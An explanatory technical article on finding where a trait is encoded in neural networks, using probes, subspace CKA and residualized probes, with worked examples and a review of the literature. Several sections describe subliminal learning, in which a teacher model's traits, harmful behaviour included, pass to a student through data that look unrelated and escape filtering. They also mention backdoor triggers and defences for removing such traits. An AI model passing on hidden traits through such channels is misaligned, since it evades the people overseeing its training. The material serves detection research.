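# Subspace-level CKA and residualized probes: locating where a trait is encoded in a neural network

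## What problem do these two measurements address?

Subspace-level centered kernel alignment (CKA) and residualized probing are two methods for finding where a neural network encodes a particular piece of information, and whether a second network encodes it in the same place. Both work on activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce as it processes an input. They are useful when a network built for one purpose also encodes information about something else. For example, the activations of a model that sorts tweets by mood may also reveal the author's dialect. The job that a model's makers openly trained it to do is its *task*, and the other property is a *trait*.

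Interest in the problem grew in 2025, when researchers showed that one language model can acquire a trait from another through training data that seem unrelated to it. Reading the data does not reveal the trait, so it makes sense to look for it inside the models.

### Representations and probes

A network turns an input into a prediction layer by layer. When it processes a sentence, the activations of the *d* neurons in one layer form a vector of *d* numbers, which is the network's representation of the sentence at that layer. Stacking the vectors for *n* sentences as rows gives an *n*-by-*d* matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares networks using matrices of this form. Each layer of BERT base, a widely used language model from Google, has 768 neurons, so a thousand sentences with one vector each give a matrix of 1,000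 rows and 768 columns.

A single neuron's column may not mean anything by itself. Information can instead lie along a *direction*, which is a weighted sum of the columns. This sum gives each sentence one number. If sentences in one dialect mostly get high numbers and sentences in another mostly get low ones, the direction encodes the dialect. A few directions together span a *subspace*.

The standard tool for detecting such a direction is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) compared to a thermometer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher collects the network's representations of labelled inputs and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, on them. The network is frozen, so training the probe doesn't change it. For a representation *h*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights and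 softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. With two possible labels, the probe reduces to one direction and a threshold along it.

High accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen means that the information is present. Low accuracy is ambiguous because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the second case with a photograph of a lion. Its raw bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person looking at them can't quickly recognize the lion. A linear probe measures only the information that a very simple model can extract, which may be less than all the information present.

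High probe accuracy also doesn't prove that training put the information there. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a handwritten-digit recognition network before any training, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% along its layers, because the random weights had already transformed the images into a form that was easier to classify. Probes are also limited to properties that researchers choose in advance and label in the inputs, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as an inherent limit of the method.

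### A task and a trait in one classifier

The tweet classifier comes from Elazar and Goldberg (2018), *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to tell positive tweets from negative ones, taking the labels from emojis and then deleting the emojis from the text. The trait was the author's race, approximated by dialect. An earlier project had sorted the tweets into African-American English and Standard American English by the author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the 166,000 training tweets on both labels, so a tweet's sentiment didn't help predict its dialect.

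They then froze the trained network and fitted a second classifier, a small network with a hidden layer, to its representations. This classifier recovered the dialect label for 64.5% of tweets, where guessing would get 50%. A linear probe might have recovered less. A network trained directly on the dialect label reached 83.9%, so the sentiment model had kept some of the available dialect information but lost much of it. When the first network was instead trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, the second classifier recovered the dialect label for 71.5% of tweets.

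Dialect is an easy trait to recover because it is so closely tied to the words themselves. But Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same pattern with labels that are less related to each other. They trained a model to predict the scores of Yelp reviews and could then identify which of 137 authors wrote a review 33% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most frequent author. They also trained a network to classify faces by gender, using faces of only one race. Its representations of new faces from four races still allowed them to infer race about 61% of the time, compared with 62% for a network trained on all four races and 43% for a constant guess. So a trait can be readable in a network even if it did not vary in the training data.

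In all these cases, the network encoded the trait as a by-product. A researcher can also make a network encode a trait on purpose, by training it on two labels at once and treating one of them as secret. Probing works the same way in either case.

### How a trait can pass from one model to another

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and explained why it works so well. A trained classifier gives a probability to every wrong answer as well as the right one, and some wrong answers get far more than others. For an image of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a much smaller one. These ratios contain much of what the teacher has learned about which things resemble each other. The student trains on the full set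 of probabilities, or on the *logits*, the raw scores from which they are computed.

A student can learn a surprising amount this way. Hinton and colleagues distilled a digit classifier into a smaller one and left every 3 out of the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the teacher's scores on images of other digits. After they corrected a single number in the student, a bias that made it too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

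A student's starting weights are usually drawn at random. This draw, fixed in practice by a number called the seed, is the network's initialization. Two otherwise identical networks start with the same weights if they share a seed and with unrelated weights if they don't. With large language models, researchers more often start from a finished model, called the *base model*, and train copies of it further in two different ways.

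That starting point matters a great deal for the effect Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025 and published in *Nature* the following April. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remained. The student came to prefer owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues searched the data for traces of the traits, both by hand and with other language models, and found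 no reliable sign of them.

Cloud and colleagues use the term "subliminal learning" for a student model acquiring a teacher's trait from data with no evident connection to that trait. In their experiments, this mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. Cloud and colleagues took this to mean that the signal consists of patterns specific to one set of starting weights. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer also occurs, though more weakly, between models with different starting weights.

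### Why an overall similarity score can miss the trait

By the usual measure, the internal representations of a student trained from a different initialization often do not look different, though one might expect them to if shared starting weights matter.

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron doesn't work when their seeds differ, because a given neuron in one has no particular counterpart in the other. CKA instead measures how similar each pair of inputs is in each network's representations, then scores how well the two patterns of similarity match, from 0 for no linear similarity to 1 for representations that are identical up to rotation and scale. Kornblith and colleagues recommended it because it can match up the corresponding layers of networks that started from different random weights. This insensitivity to initialization is a drawback when CKA is used to detect a trait whose transfer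 depends on the initialization.

In a made-up version of the tweet classifier, a model represents each tweet by two numbers. The first is +10 or −10 depending on sentiment, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on dialect. A second model has the same first number, but its second number is +1 or −1 at random. If sentiment and dialect are balanced and independent, and there are enough tweets, CKA between the two models is 0.9999, even though a probe can read dialect perfectly from the first model and can only guess it from the second. The high score is correct, because the models share nearly everything that makes their activations vary, and dialect accounts for only about 1% of that variation.

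Real networks behave similarly, though less neatly. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT base and deleted its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those of least variation. After each deletion they compared the result with the original representation, and counted the difference as detectable if it was larger than the one CKA finds between two BERTs with different seeds. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. The probe had therefore lost more than half of its accuracy above chance by the time CKA showed a larger change than a new seed would cause.

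Two students can both score as near copies of their teacher even if only one has picked up the teacher's trait, so a high score doesn't show whether a student has the trait.

### Two narrower questions

Subspace CKA deals with this by discarding most of each representation before comparing the models. The researcher finds the direction, or the few directions, that separate inputs by the trait label, and keeps only each input's position along them. Subspace CKA then measures whether the two models agree along those directions. In the made-up example, the score drops from 0.9999 to 0 because only the coin toss is left to compare.

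*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives some reason to expect that so few directions could be enough. It reports that in two open-source language models, an instruction such as "love owls" has close to the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations, and that the student learns a vector aligned with that one.

The residualized probe addresses a different problem, that a probe may predict the trait using only information about the task. Elazar and Goldberg faced this problem when they deliberately unbalanced some of their training data to imitate real datasets. If 80% of the positive tweets come from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from a network that represents only sentiment. That accuracy would not show that the network encodes gender, so Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their second classifier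 on balanced data. When the data cannot be balanced, or a researcher wants to check that they are, the researcher can instead estimate how much of the trait the task information predicts, remove that part, and see whether the representation predicts any of the rest. This tests whether the representation contains more information about the trait than the model's task outputs do.

Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues used the two measurements together in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, a paper for an IEEE cybersecurity symposium in October 2025. They claim that how much of a trait passes from teacher to student depends on how closely the two models align within the trait's subspace, not on how similar they are overall. They present this as a correction to earlier work, which they say attributed the transfer to overall similarity. For that view they cite the summary by Cloud and colleagues,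 which attributes the effect to shared initialization and does not mention CKA.

The two studies also use "transfer" differently. Cloud and colleagues count a trait as transferred when the student acts on it, for example by naming owls when asked for its favourite animal. For Okatan and colleagues, it is enough that a linear probe can read the trait from the student's representations. Their trait is a second, secret label on synthetic sentences, and their students have no output for that label.

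## How is the subspace that carries a trait found?

Comparing two models along a trait's directions requires finding those directions first. The common method is to train a linear probe on the trait and keep the directions it uses. Okatan and colleagues used about the simplest version of this method on BERT-tiny, a small BERT model with 128 neurons per layer.

### From labelled inputs to a projection

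As with any probe, the researcher first collects one representation per labelled input. With BERT models, this is usually the vector at the [CLS] token, which starts every input, because BERT classifiers use that vector to make their predictions.

The next step is to fit a logistic regression, a linear probe for two classes. It estimates the probability that an input has the trait as 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))), where *h* is the representation, *w* is a vector of *d* weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on long weight vectors (regularization).

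The length of *w* doesn't indicate where the trait is, and a probe for several classes has several weight vectors, which may overlap. QR factorization solves both problems by writing the *d*-by-*c* matrix of weight vectors as *W* = *QR*. The columns of *Q* have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and *R* contains the coefficients for rebuilding *W* from them. The first *k* columns of *Q* form the basis *U*, a *d*-by-*k* matrix. If there is only one weight vector, QR just rescales it to length 1.

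Finally, the researcher multiplies the *n*-by-*d* matrix of representations, *Z*, by *U*, which gives a matrix with one row per input and *k* columns. Okatan and colleagues set *k* to 1, found *U* in the teacher, and projected both the teacher's and the student's representations onto it, reducing each sentence from 128 numbers to one.

A probe's raw scores can also serve as coordinates. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, plot them this way to study why language models choose wrong answers when a probe can read the right ones from their activations. But if two of the probe's weight vectors point in similar directions, the raw scores include the shared part twice, which would distort a similarity score like CKA.

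### How many directions a label can give

A probe for *c* classes has one weight vector per class and, leaving out the constants, gives class *i* the probability exp(*w*ᵢ·*h*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*h*). Adding the same vector *v* to every weight vector multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(*v*·*h*), so the probabilities stay the same. They therefore depend only on the differences between weight vectors. Two classes have one difference, *w*₁ − *w*₂, so a two-class trait gives one direction however many neurons the layer has.

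For *c* classes, the researcher subtracts the average weight vector from each class's weight vector. The centered vectors sum to zero, so they span at most *c* − 1 dimensions. Park and colleagues use four-option questions, so at most three directions can affect the probe's answer.

Skipping the subtraction can put a meaningless direction into the basis. When gradient descent trains a probe, its updates to the different classes' weight vectors add up to zero, so their average never changes. A probe that starts from random weights and has no penalty therefore ends with the same random average, and QR does not remove this irrelevant part.

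The limit of *c* − 1 directions applies to the probe. The network may spread a two-class trait over two or more directions, which a single logistic regression will combine into one weighted sum.

QR also doesn't rank the directions. Its first column is the first class's weight vector, rescaled, and its second is the part of the second class's vector perpendicular to the first, also rescaled, so renumbering the classes changes which directions come first. The order doesn't matter if the researcher keeps the whole span, but singular value decomposition (SVD) is better for keeping fewer directions. With the weight vectors as the rows of *W*, SVD factors it as *W* = *L*Λ*V*ᵀ, where the columns of *L* and of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal of Λ lists the singular values from largest to smallest. The first *k* columns of *V* are the directions in representation space to which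 the probe gives the most weight.

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) applied SVD to probes that estimate how far each patch of a photograph is from the camera. The probes sort distances into bins, and SVD can find no more directions than there are bins (256, for example). For an image model called MAE, 32 directions were enough to recover more than 98% of the full probe's performance. Another model, DINOv2, needed at least 64. The method assumes that large weights mark important directions. This can fail when activations barely vary along a heavily weighted direction, because that direction then has little effect on how the probe's output varies.

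### Class averages and discriminants

A researcher can also find a direction without a probe, by subtracting one class's average representation from the other's: *v* = μ₁ − μ₀. This difference of means is the direction in which the trait shifts the activations if the shift is the same for all inputs and nothing else differs between the two groups. The first condition is plausible for at least some traits, such as the love of owls, which acts much like one fixed vector.

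The second condition is easy to violate. In the made-up tweet classifier, the first number is ±10 for sentiment and the second is ±1 for dialect. If 80% of tweets in one dialect are positive and 80% in the other are negative, the first number averages +6 in one dialect and −6 in the other. The difference of means is then (12, 2), which points almost entirely along sentiment.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, avoided this problem with matched pairs. To find the direction for land versus water backgrounds in pictures of birds, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. Everything specific to a bird then cancels when the representations for one background are subtracted from those for the other.

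Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for noise by computing *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance. This is a *d*-by-*d* table of how much each neuron varies, and how much pairs of neurons vary together, among inputs with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. In the unbalanced tweet data, sentiment still varies widely within each dialect, while the second number doesn't vary at all. With a small constant added to Σ so that it has an inverse, the discriminant correctly puts nearly all its weight on the second number.

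The method assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If the activations in each class are also normally distributed, no classifier does better. Logistic regression assumes less about the distribution, but it finds the same direction when both assumptions hold and there are enough data. For *c* classes, the directions are the leading eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹*B*, where *B* is the covariance of the class averages, and again there are at most *c* − 1 of them.

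### Why a probe's weights can mislead

Discriminant weights have a drawback of their own. Suppose that a trait raises the average activation of one neuron by 1 and leaves a second neuron unchanged. Both neurons have noise with variance 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.8. So Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the mean difference is (1, 0), and the calculation is:

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1/0.36) · (1, −0.8)

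The second neuron gets 80% as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign, although its activation has no relation to the trait.

The second neuron has a weight because it helps remove noise. Much of the noise in the first neuron also appears in the second, so subtracting 0.8 times the second cancels the shared part and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. With normally distributed noise and balanced classes, the first neuron alone identifies the trait 69% of the time, the second alone 50% (chance), and the weighted combination 80%.

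Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers often interpreted classifier weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In one of the paper's examples, a measurement channel that does not differ between the classes gets twice the weight of the channel that does. The paper warns that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

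Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a *filter*, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a *pattern*. Multiplying a filter *w* by the covariance of all the data, Σₓ, and dividing by the variance of the filter's output gives its pattern: *a* = Σₓ*w* / var(*w*·*x*). In the two-neuron example, Σₓ*w* is (0.61, 0), so the pattern correctly excludes the second neuron. For a two-class label and a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern points the same way as the difference of means. A filter and its pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only if the neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, and Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

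The same thing happens in artificial networks. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that linear classifiers accurately predict whether a concept is present but estimate its direction imprecisely, and it recommends using patterns instead. When Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier to stop relying on the background, the difference of means worked better than the probes they tried. Besides correlated noise, another cause is that probes can exploit spurious correlations, as Leask and Al Moubayed point out. These correlations happen to hold in the data but have nothing to do with the property.

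A probe direction taken from one model can do badly on another that encodes the trait in exactly the same way, if their noise differs. Suppose that a student encodes the trait in the same neuron as its teacher, with the same strength, but the noise in its two neurons has a correlation of −0.8. The teacher's weights (1, −0.8) now add noise instead of cancelling it, and identify the trait only 62% of the time in the student, compared with 80% in the teacher. Along (1, 0), accuracy is 69% in both models.

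Okatan and colleagues take their basis from logistic regression weights, so it is a filter. How far it is from the pattern depends on how their teacher's 128 neurons are correlated. Any tilt away from the pattern also affects the subspace CKA score. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means would be an easy check, since it needs no new training.

### Directions from two models or many datasets

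The methods so far all need trait labels. Contrastive principal component analysis instead compares a further-trained model with its base model. It finds the unit vector *v* that maximizes *v*ᵀ(Σ_tuned − αΣ_base)*v*, where Σ_tuned and Σ_base are the covariances of the two models' activations on the same inputs, and α sets how heavily to penalize variation already present in the base model. The solution is the top eigenvector of Σ_tuned − αΣ_base, and the top *k* eigenvectors span a *k*-dimensional subspace. The method assumes that the trait makes activations vary more in the tuned model, and that the two models' neurons still correspond to each other.

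Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, used it to look for directions related to refusing harmful requests. Their version isn't entirely label-free, because they picked α = 100 from eight candidates according to how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests. The result also doesn't always match the difference of means, which was within 20 degrees of the subspace spanned by the top five contrastive directions in five of eight models and further away in the other three.

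Contrastive analysis can find any change caused by the extra training, not only the trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for subliminal learning, where a researcher may suspect that a teacher has an unwanted trait without knowing which one. A single teacher generates *m* datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the same base model is trained on each. Each copy's change in weights, Δⱼ, combines the skills needed for its task with the trait. The skills differ between tasks, but the teacher should pass on the trait to about the same degree every time.

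The method therefore looks for the part of the weight change that is most consistent across datasets. With Δ̄ as the average change and *S* as the covariance of the changes between datasets, the estimate is *S*⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1. This has the same form as the discriminant, with disagreement between datasets in the place of noise. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the trait direction if three conditions hold:

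- The trait is present in every update and varies much less between datasets, relative to its average size, than any shared skill does.
- The strength of the trait is unrelated to how much a dataset uses each skill.
- The datasets are varied enough for their task-specific parts to cancel out on average.

They tested this on animal preferences in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ten tasks that included number sequences, code and news summaries. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks, then removed some or all of the held-out task's update along that direction. This suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

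Egan and colleagues describe two ways the method can fail. It won't find a trait that transfers unevenly across datasets, and it won't separate the trait from skill if the tasks require the trait. They consider the first failure largely harmless, because a trait that transfers erratically is unlikely to appear reliably in the student. That argument is weaker for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and they leave such conditional traits to future work. Their experiments also made consistent transfer likely, because they used the same instruction to produce the trait in every task.

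The formula returns a direction even when there is no trait. To test what a direction does, Egan and colleagues subtract several times its component from the update and read the model's output. At intermediate strengths, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This result is useful as a warning sign, but they don't fully explain it. Subtracting more than the whole component reverses the component's sign, so one might expect the model to avoid the animal instead.

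This direction is in weight space, so it can't serve directly as the basis *U* for projecting activations. To get such a basis, a researcher would have to move the model's weights along the direction and record how its activations shift.

### Choosing the layer, the number of directions and the penalty

Okatan and colleagues compare models only at the summary vector, but the best layer to examine generally depends on the property. Zhou and colleagues trained probes throughout DINOv2 and found that surface orientation was easiest to read at layer 18, distance at layer 21 and object type at layer 24. A trait may likewise be easiest to read at a different layer from the task.

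Linear methods can miss a trait at a single layer even when the layer still encodes it. Fel and colleagues equalized the average representations of land and water backgrounds at the ninth layer of DINOv2. A newly trained linear probe then scored 0.59 at detecting the background, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. Results also depend on the position in the text. Lee and colleagues found only weak separation between harmful and harmless requests at the first token (a word or piece of a word), but substantial separation at the last token or in the average over all tokens.

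*k* is 1 for a two-class trait with a single probe. With more classes, the researcher can raise *k* until accuracy on new inputs stops improving. Directions added beyond that point can carry task information, which the subspace was meant to exclude. At *k* = *d*, subspace CKA is the same as global CKA.

Regularization changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. A standard way to regularize the discriminant is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ, which makes the weights in the two-neuron example proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). The second neuron's weight shrinks to −0.4 at λ = 1 and −0.08 at λ = 9, so a heavy penalty brings the discriminant close to the difference of means. Logistic regression with balanced classes behaves the same way. Two researchers with the same data but different software settings can therefore find noticeably different subspaces. The penalty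 is usually chosen by accuracy on new inputs, which selects the best filter but not necessarily the best estimate of the pattern.

### Testing the direction on new inputs

A linear probe with many weights can fit even random labels. In 128 dimensions, it can perfectly separate almost any 129 points, however they are labeled. So the researcher should fit the direction on one set of inputs and measure accuracy or similarity on another. Choosing the layer or the penalty by comparing results requires a third set.

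Lee and colleagues fitted their directions on half of the prompts and measured the separation of harmful from harmless requests on the other half. In their four main models, the two groups' averages on the new prompts were about three standard deviations apart. Across fourteen models, the gap was on average only 0.07 smaller than on the prompts used for fitting, so there was little overfitting. Okatan and colleagues computed their similarity scores on a validation set but don't say which sentences they used to fit the direction.

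Good accuracy on new inputs doesn't determine the direction, because quite different weight vectors can classify about equally well. To measure how much the direction varies, the researcher can resample the inputs with replacement several times, refit the probe on each sample, and compute the absolute cosine between the resulting directions. For unrelated directions in 128 dimensions, this is typically around 0.09. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, but the two directions are still 60 degrees apart. For subspaces with several dimensions, the researcher can compute principal angles instead.

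As a related check, Zhou and colleagues trained each probe from three random starting points. For DINOv2, the similarity of the resulting subspaces was above 0.93 when they kept up to 16 directions, and low when they kept 64 or more. The extra directions that improved DINOv2's accuracy were therefore also the least reproducible. This check does not measure how the subspace would change with different images. It is also uninformative for logistic regression with the standard penalty on squared weights, because that has a single best solution regardless of where the fitting starts.

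Okatan and colleagues resampled their data 200 times to get confidence intervals for leakage, which is how far the student's probe accuracy exceeds chance. They give no intervals for subspace CKA and don't report how much the teacher's direction changes between samples. Probe weights are least certain along directions in which the activations vary little. In the two-neuron example, the sampling error in the probe weights is about three times as large along (1, −1), where the shared noise cancels, as along (1, 1). The difference of means instead has its largest errors along directions in which the activations vary most.

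## How is CKA computed inside a subspace, and what does the number mean?

Subspace CKA is linear CKA computed after projecting both models' activations onto the trait direction. It has most of the quirks of ordinary CKA, and the projection adds others.

### Linear CKA

Let *X* and *Y* be the two models' matrices of activations for the same *n* inputs. They can have different numbers of columns. The first step is centering, which means subtracting each column's average from that column. Linear CKA is then:

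CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. Each entry of *X*ᵀ*Y* measures how strongly a neuron in one model varies together with a neuron in the other. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the score so that it equals 1 when *X* and *Y* are identical.

Kornblith and colleagues also interpret the formula as a comparison of two tables. *XX*ᵀ is an *n*-by-*n* table of the dot products between the first model's representations of the inputs, so it shows which inputs that model represents similarly. *YY*ᵀ is the same table for the second model. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖², so CKA is the cosine between the two tables.

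Four made-up inputs are enough to do the calculation by hand. Each has a task label *t* and a trait label *s*, and every combination occurs once:

| Input | *t* | *s* | *ts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Model A has two neurons, with activations [3*t*, *s*]. Model B has [3*t*, *ts*]. The columns *t*, *s* and *ts* are uncorrelated, so the only nonzero entry of AᵀB is 36, from the task neurons. AᵀA and BᵀB both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore 36² / (36² + 4²) = 0.988.

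A linear probe can read the trait perfectly from A. In B, no weighted sum of the two neurons correlates with the trait, so logistic regression gives both neurons zero weight. B does encode the trait nonlinearly, since the product of its two neurons is 3*s*, but a linear probe can't compute that product. Both models therefore encode the task linearly, but only A encodes the trait linearly, and their CKA is 0.988.

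Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its CKA with another model. If *R* is a rotation, the table of dot products for *XR* is *XRR*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ. Reflections and reorderings of the neurons have no effect for the same reason. Multiplying all the activations by one constant has no effect either, because the constant cancels. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget parts of their training, gives short proofs of both properties and shows that CKA barely changes when the scaling factor differs slightly between neurons.

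Stretching some directions much more than others changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, because networks trained from different seeds tend to have the same large directions. A measure that ignored the size of directions would give two networks that match only in their largest directions the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

### Why the largest directions dominate

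Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the amount of variation along the *i*-th component of *X*, and let *u*ᵢ be a vector of length 1 that contains the inputs' relative positions along it. With μⱼ and *v*ⱼ as the same quantities for *Y*:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²)

CKA weights each match between a component of one model and a component of the other by the product of their variances. Comparing a model with a near copy of itself therefore weights each component by the square of its variance.

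Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by replacing one component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance. CKA between the original and altered data should then equal the sum of the other components' squared variances divided by the sum of all the components' squared variances. Brain recordings from five experiments matched this prediction. In model A, the variances are 9 and 1, so replacing the trait column, which accounts for 10% of the variance, lowers CKA only from 1 to 81/82, or 0.988.

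Their main experiment shows that data can get a high similarity score while containing less information about the experiment than the real recording. They started from random noise and gradually adjusted it to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, testing along the way how well a decoder could read the experimental variables from it. In one recording, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, the decoder identified which of the two they were attending to less accurately from the adjusted data than from the real recording. Cloos and colleagues also found no general threshold for a good score. For one dataset, the score at which the adjusted data contained most of the experimental information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure.

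Other measures are less dominated by large components. *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations* (Saini, Shiao and colleagues, 2025) describes each input as a combination of other inputs and compares models by those combinations. The paper presents this comparison as more sensitive than linear CKA.

CKA also depends on the choice of inputs. According to *Dogs aren’t Cars*, which describes winning entries in a 2026 challenge on comparing representations, CKA on images from many categories mostly measures whether two models sort the images into the same categories. Using only pictures of dogs removes this shared signal and reveals disagreements between architectures. However, when Kornblith and colleagues earlier compared networks of one architecture on small images in ten classes, they found that CKA within a single class was about the same as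 on all the images.

A researcher looking for a trait could likewise compare models only on inputs with the same task label, so that centering removes the task signal. But this also changes the question, because B's second column *ts* equals *s* when *t* is +1 and −*s* when *t* is −1. CKA between A and B is therefore 1 within each task class, although no linear probe can read the trait from B when the classes are mixed. The researcher could instead regress the task information out of the representations first. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related correction, which regresses the similarity between the inputs out of each model's table of similarities. The corrected CKA still doesn't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled.

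### High scores between unrelated models

CKA on a limited number of inputs is biased upward, and the bias can be enormous. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a matrix of random numbers, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. The matrices had nothing in common, but standard CKA rose as the number of columns grew. An approximation they quote, for two random matrices with *p* columns each, simplifies to:

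CKA ≈ *p* / (*p* + *n* + 1)

With 128 neurons, the width of BERT-tiny, two unrelated representations would score about 0.11 on 1,000 inputs and 0.56 on 100. With 768 neurons, the width of BERT base, they would score about 0.43 on 1,000 inputs.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the tables *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, which contain each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive, so the two diagonals match whatever the models represent, and in wide networks they are much larger than the other entries. Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero and then centers each table *K* with a slightly different formula. For *i* ≠ *j*, the new entry is:

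*K*ᵢⱼ − (sum of row *i*)/(*n* − 2) − (sum of column *j*)/(*n* − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

The diagonal stays at zero. The score is again the cosine between the two tables, and it can now range from −1 to 1. In the experiment with random matrices, the score stayed near zero at every width. Some bias remains in principle. CKA is a ratio, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that it has no unbiased estimator.

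A shuffled control tests for the same problem without a new formula. The researcher randomly reorders the rows of one matrix, so that each input's activations in one model are paired with those of a random input in the other, and recomputes the score. Murphy and colleagues did this with brain scans of people looking at photographs and two image-recognition networks' activations for the same photographs. Standard CKA was only slightly higher for the correctly paired data than for the shuffled data, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans, mainly in early visual areas.

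Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA partly responds to the general structure of brain data. Averaged over all possible shuffles, CKA is exactly √(*D*₁*D*₂)/(*n* − 1), where *D* is each model's effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², and *n* is the number of inputs. This average therefore depends only on *n* and on how evenly each model's variance is spread.

A single direction has an effective dimension of 1, so the average shuffled score is 1/(*n* − 1), or about 0.001 with 1,000 inputs. The bias that can ruin a comparison of whole representations therefore almost disappears along one direction, as long as the researcher found that direction using other inputs.

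A stable score can still require many inputs when the comparison covers whole representations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images.

### Projecting before comparing

For subspace CKA, the researcher multiplies both centered matrices by the basis *U* before applying the formula. With *Z*ₜ for the teacher's activations and *Z*ₛ for the student's:

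CKA_sub = CKA(*Z*ₜ*U*, *Z*ₛ*U*)

The basis can have any number of columns up to the number of neurons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, describes a similar series of comparisons, first on the full representation, then on the directions that separate each pair of possible answers, and finally on the single direction that separates two answers.

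The definition of subspace CKA in Okatan and colleagues' paper has a mistake. They define the projected matrices correctly and use them on the left-hand side of the formula, but the right-hand side uses the unprojected matrices, which makes it the formula for global CKA. This is probably a typo, since they report very different values for the two measures, such as 0.979 and 0.630 for the same student. Readers can check this in their released code.

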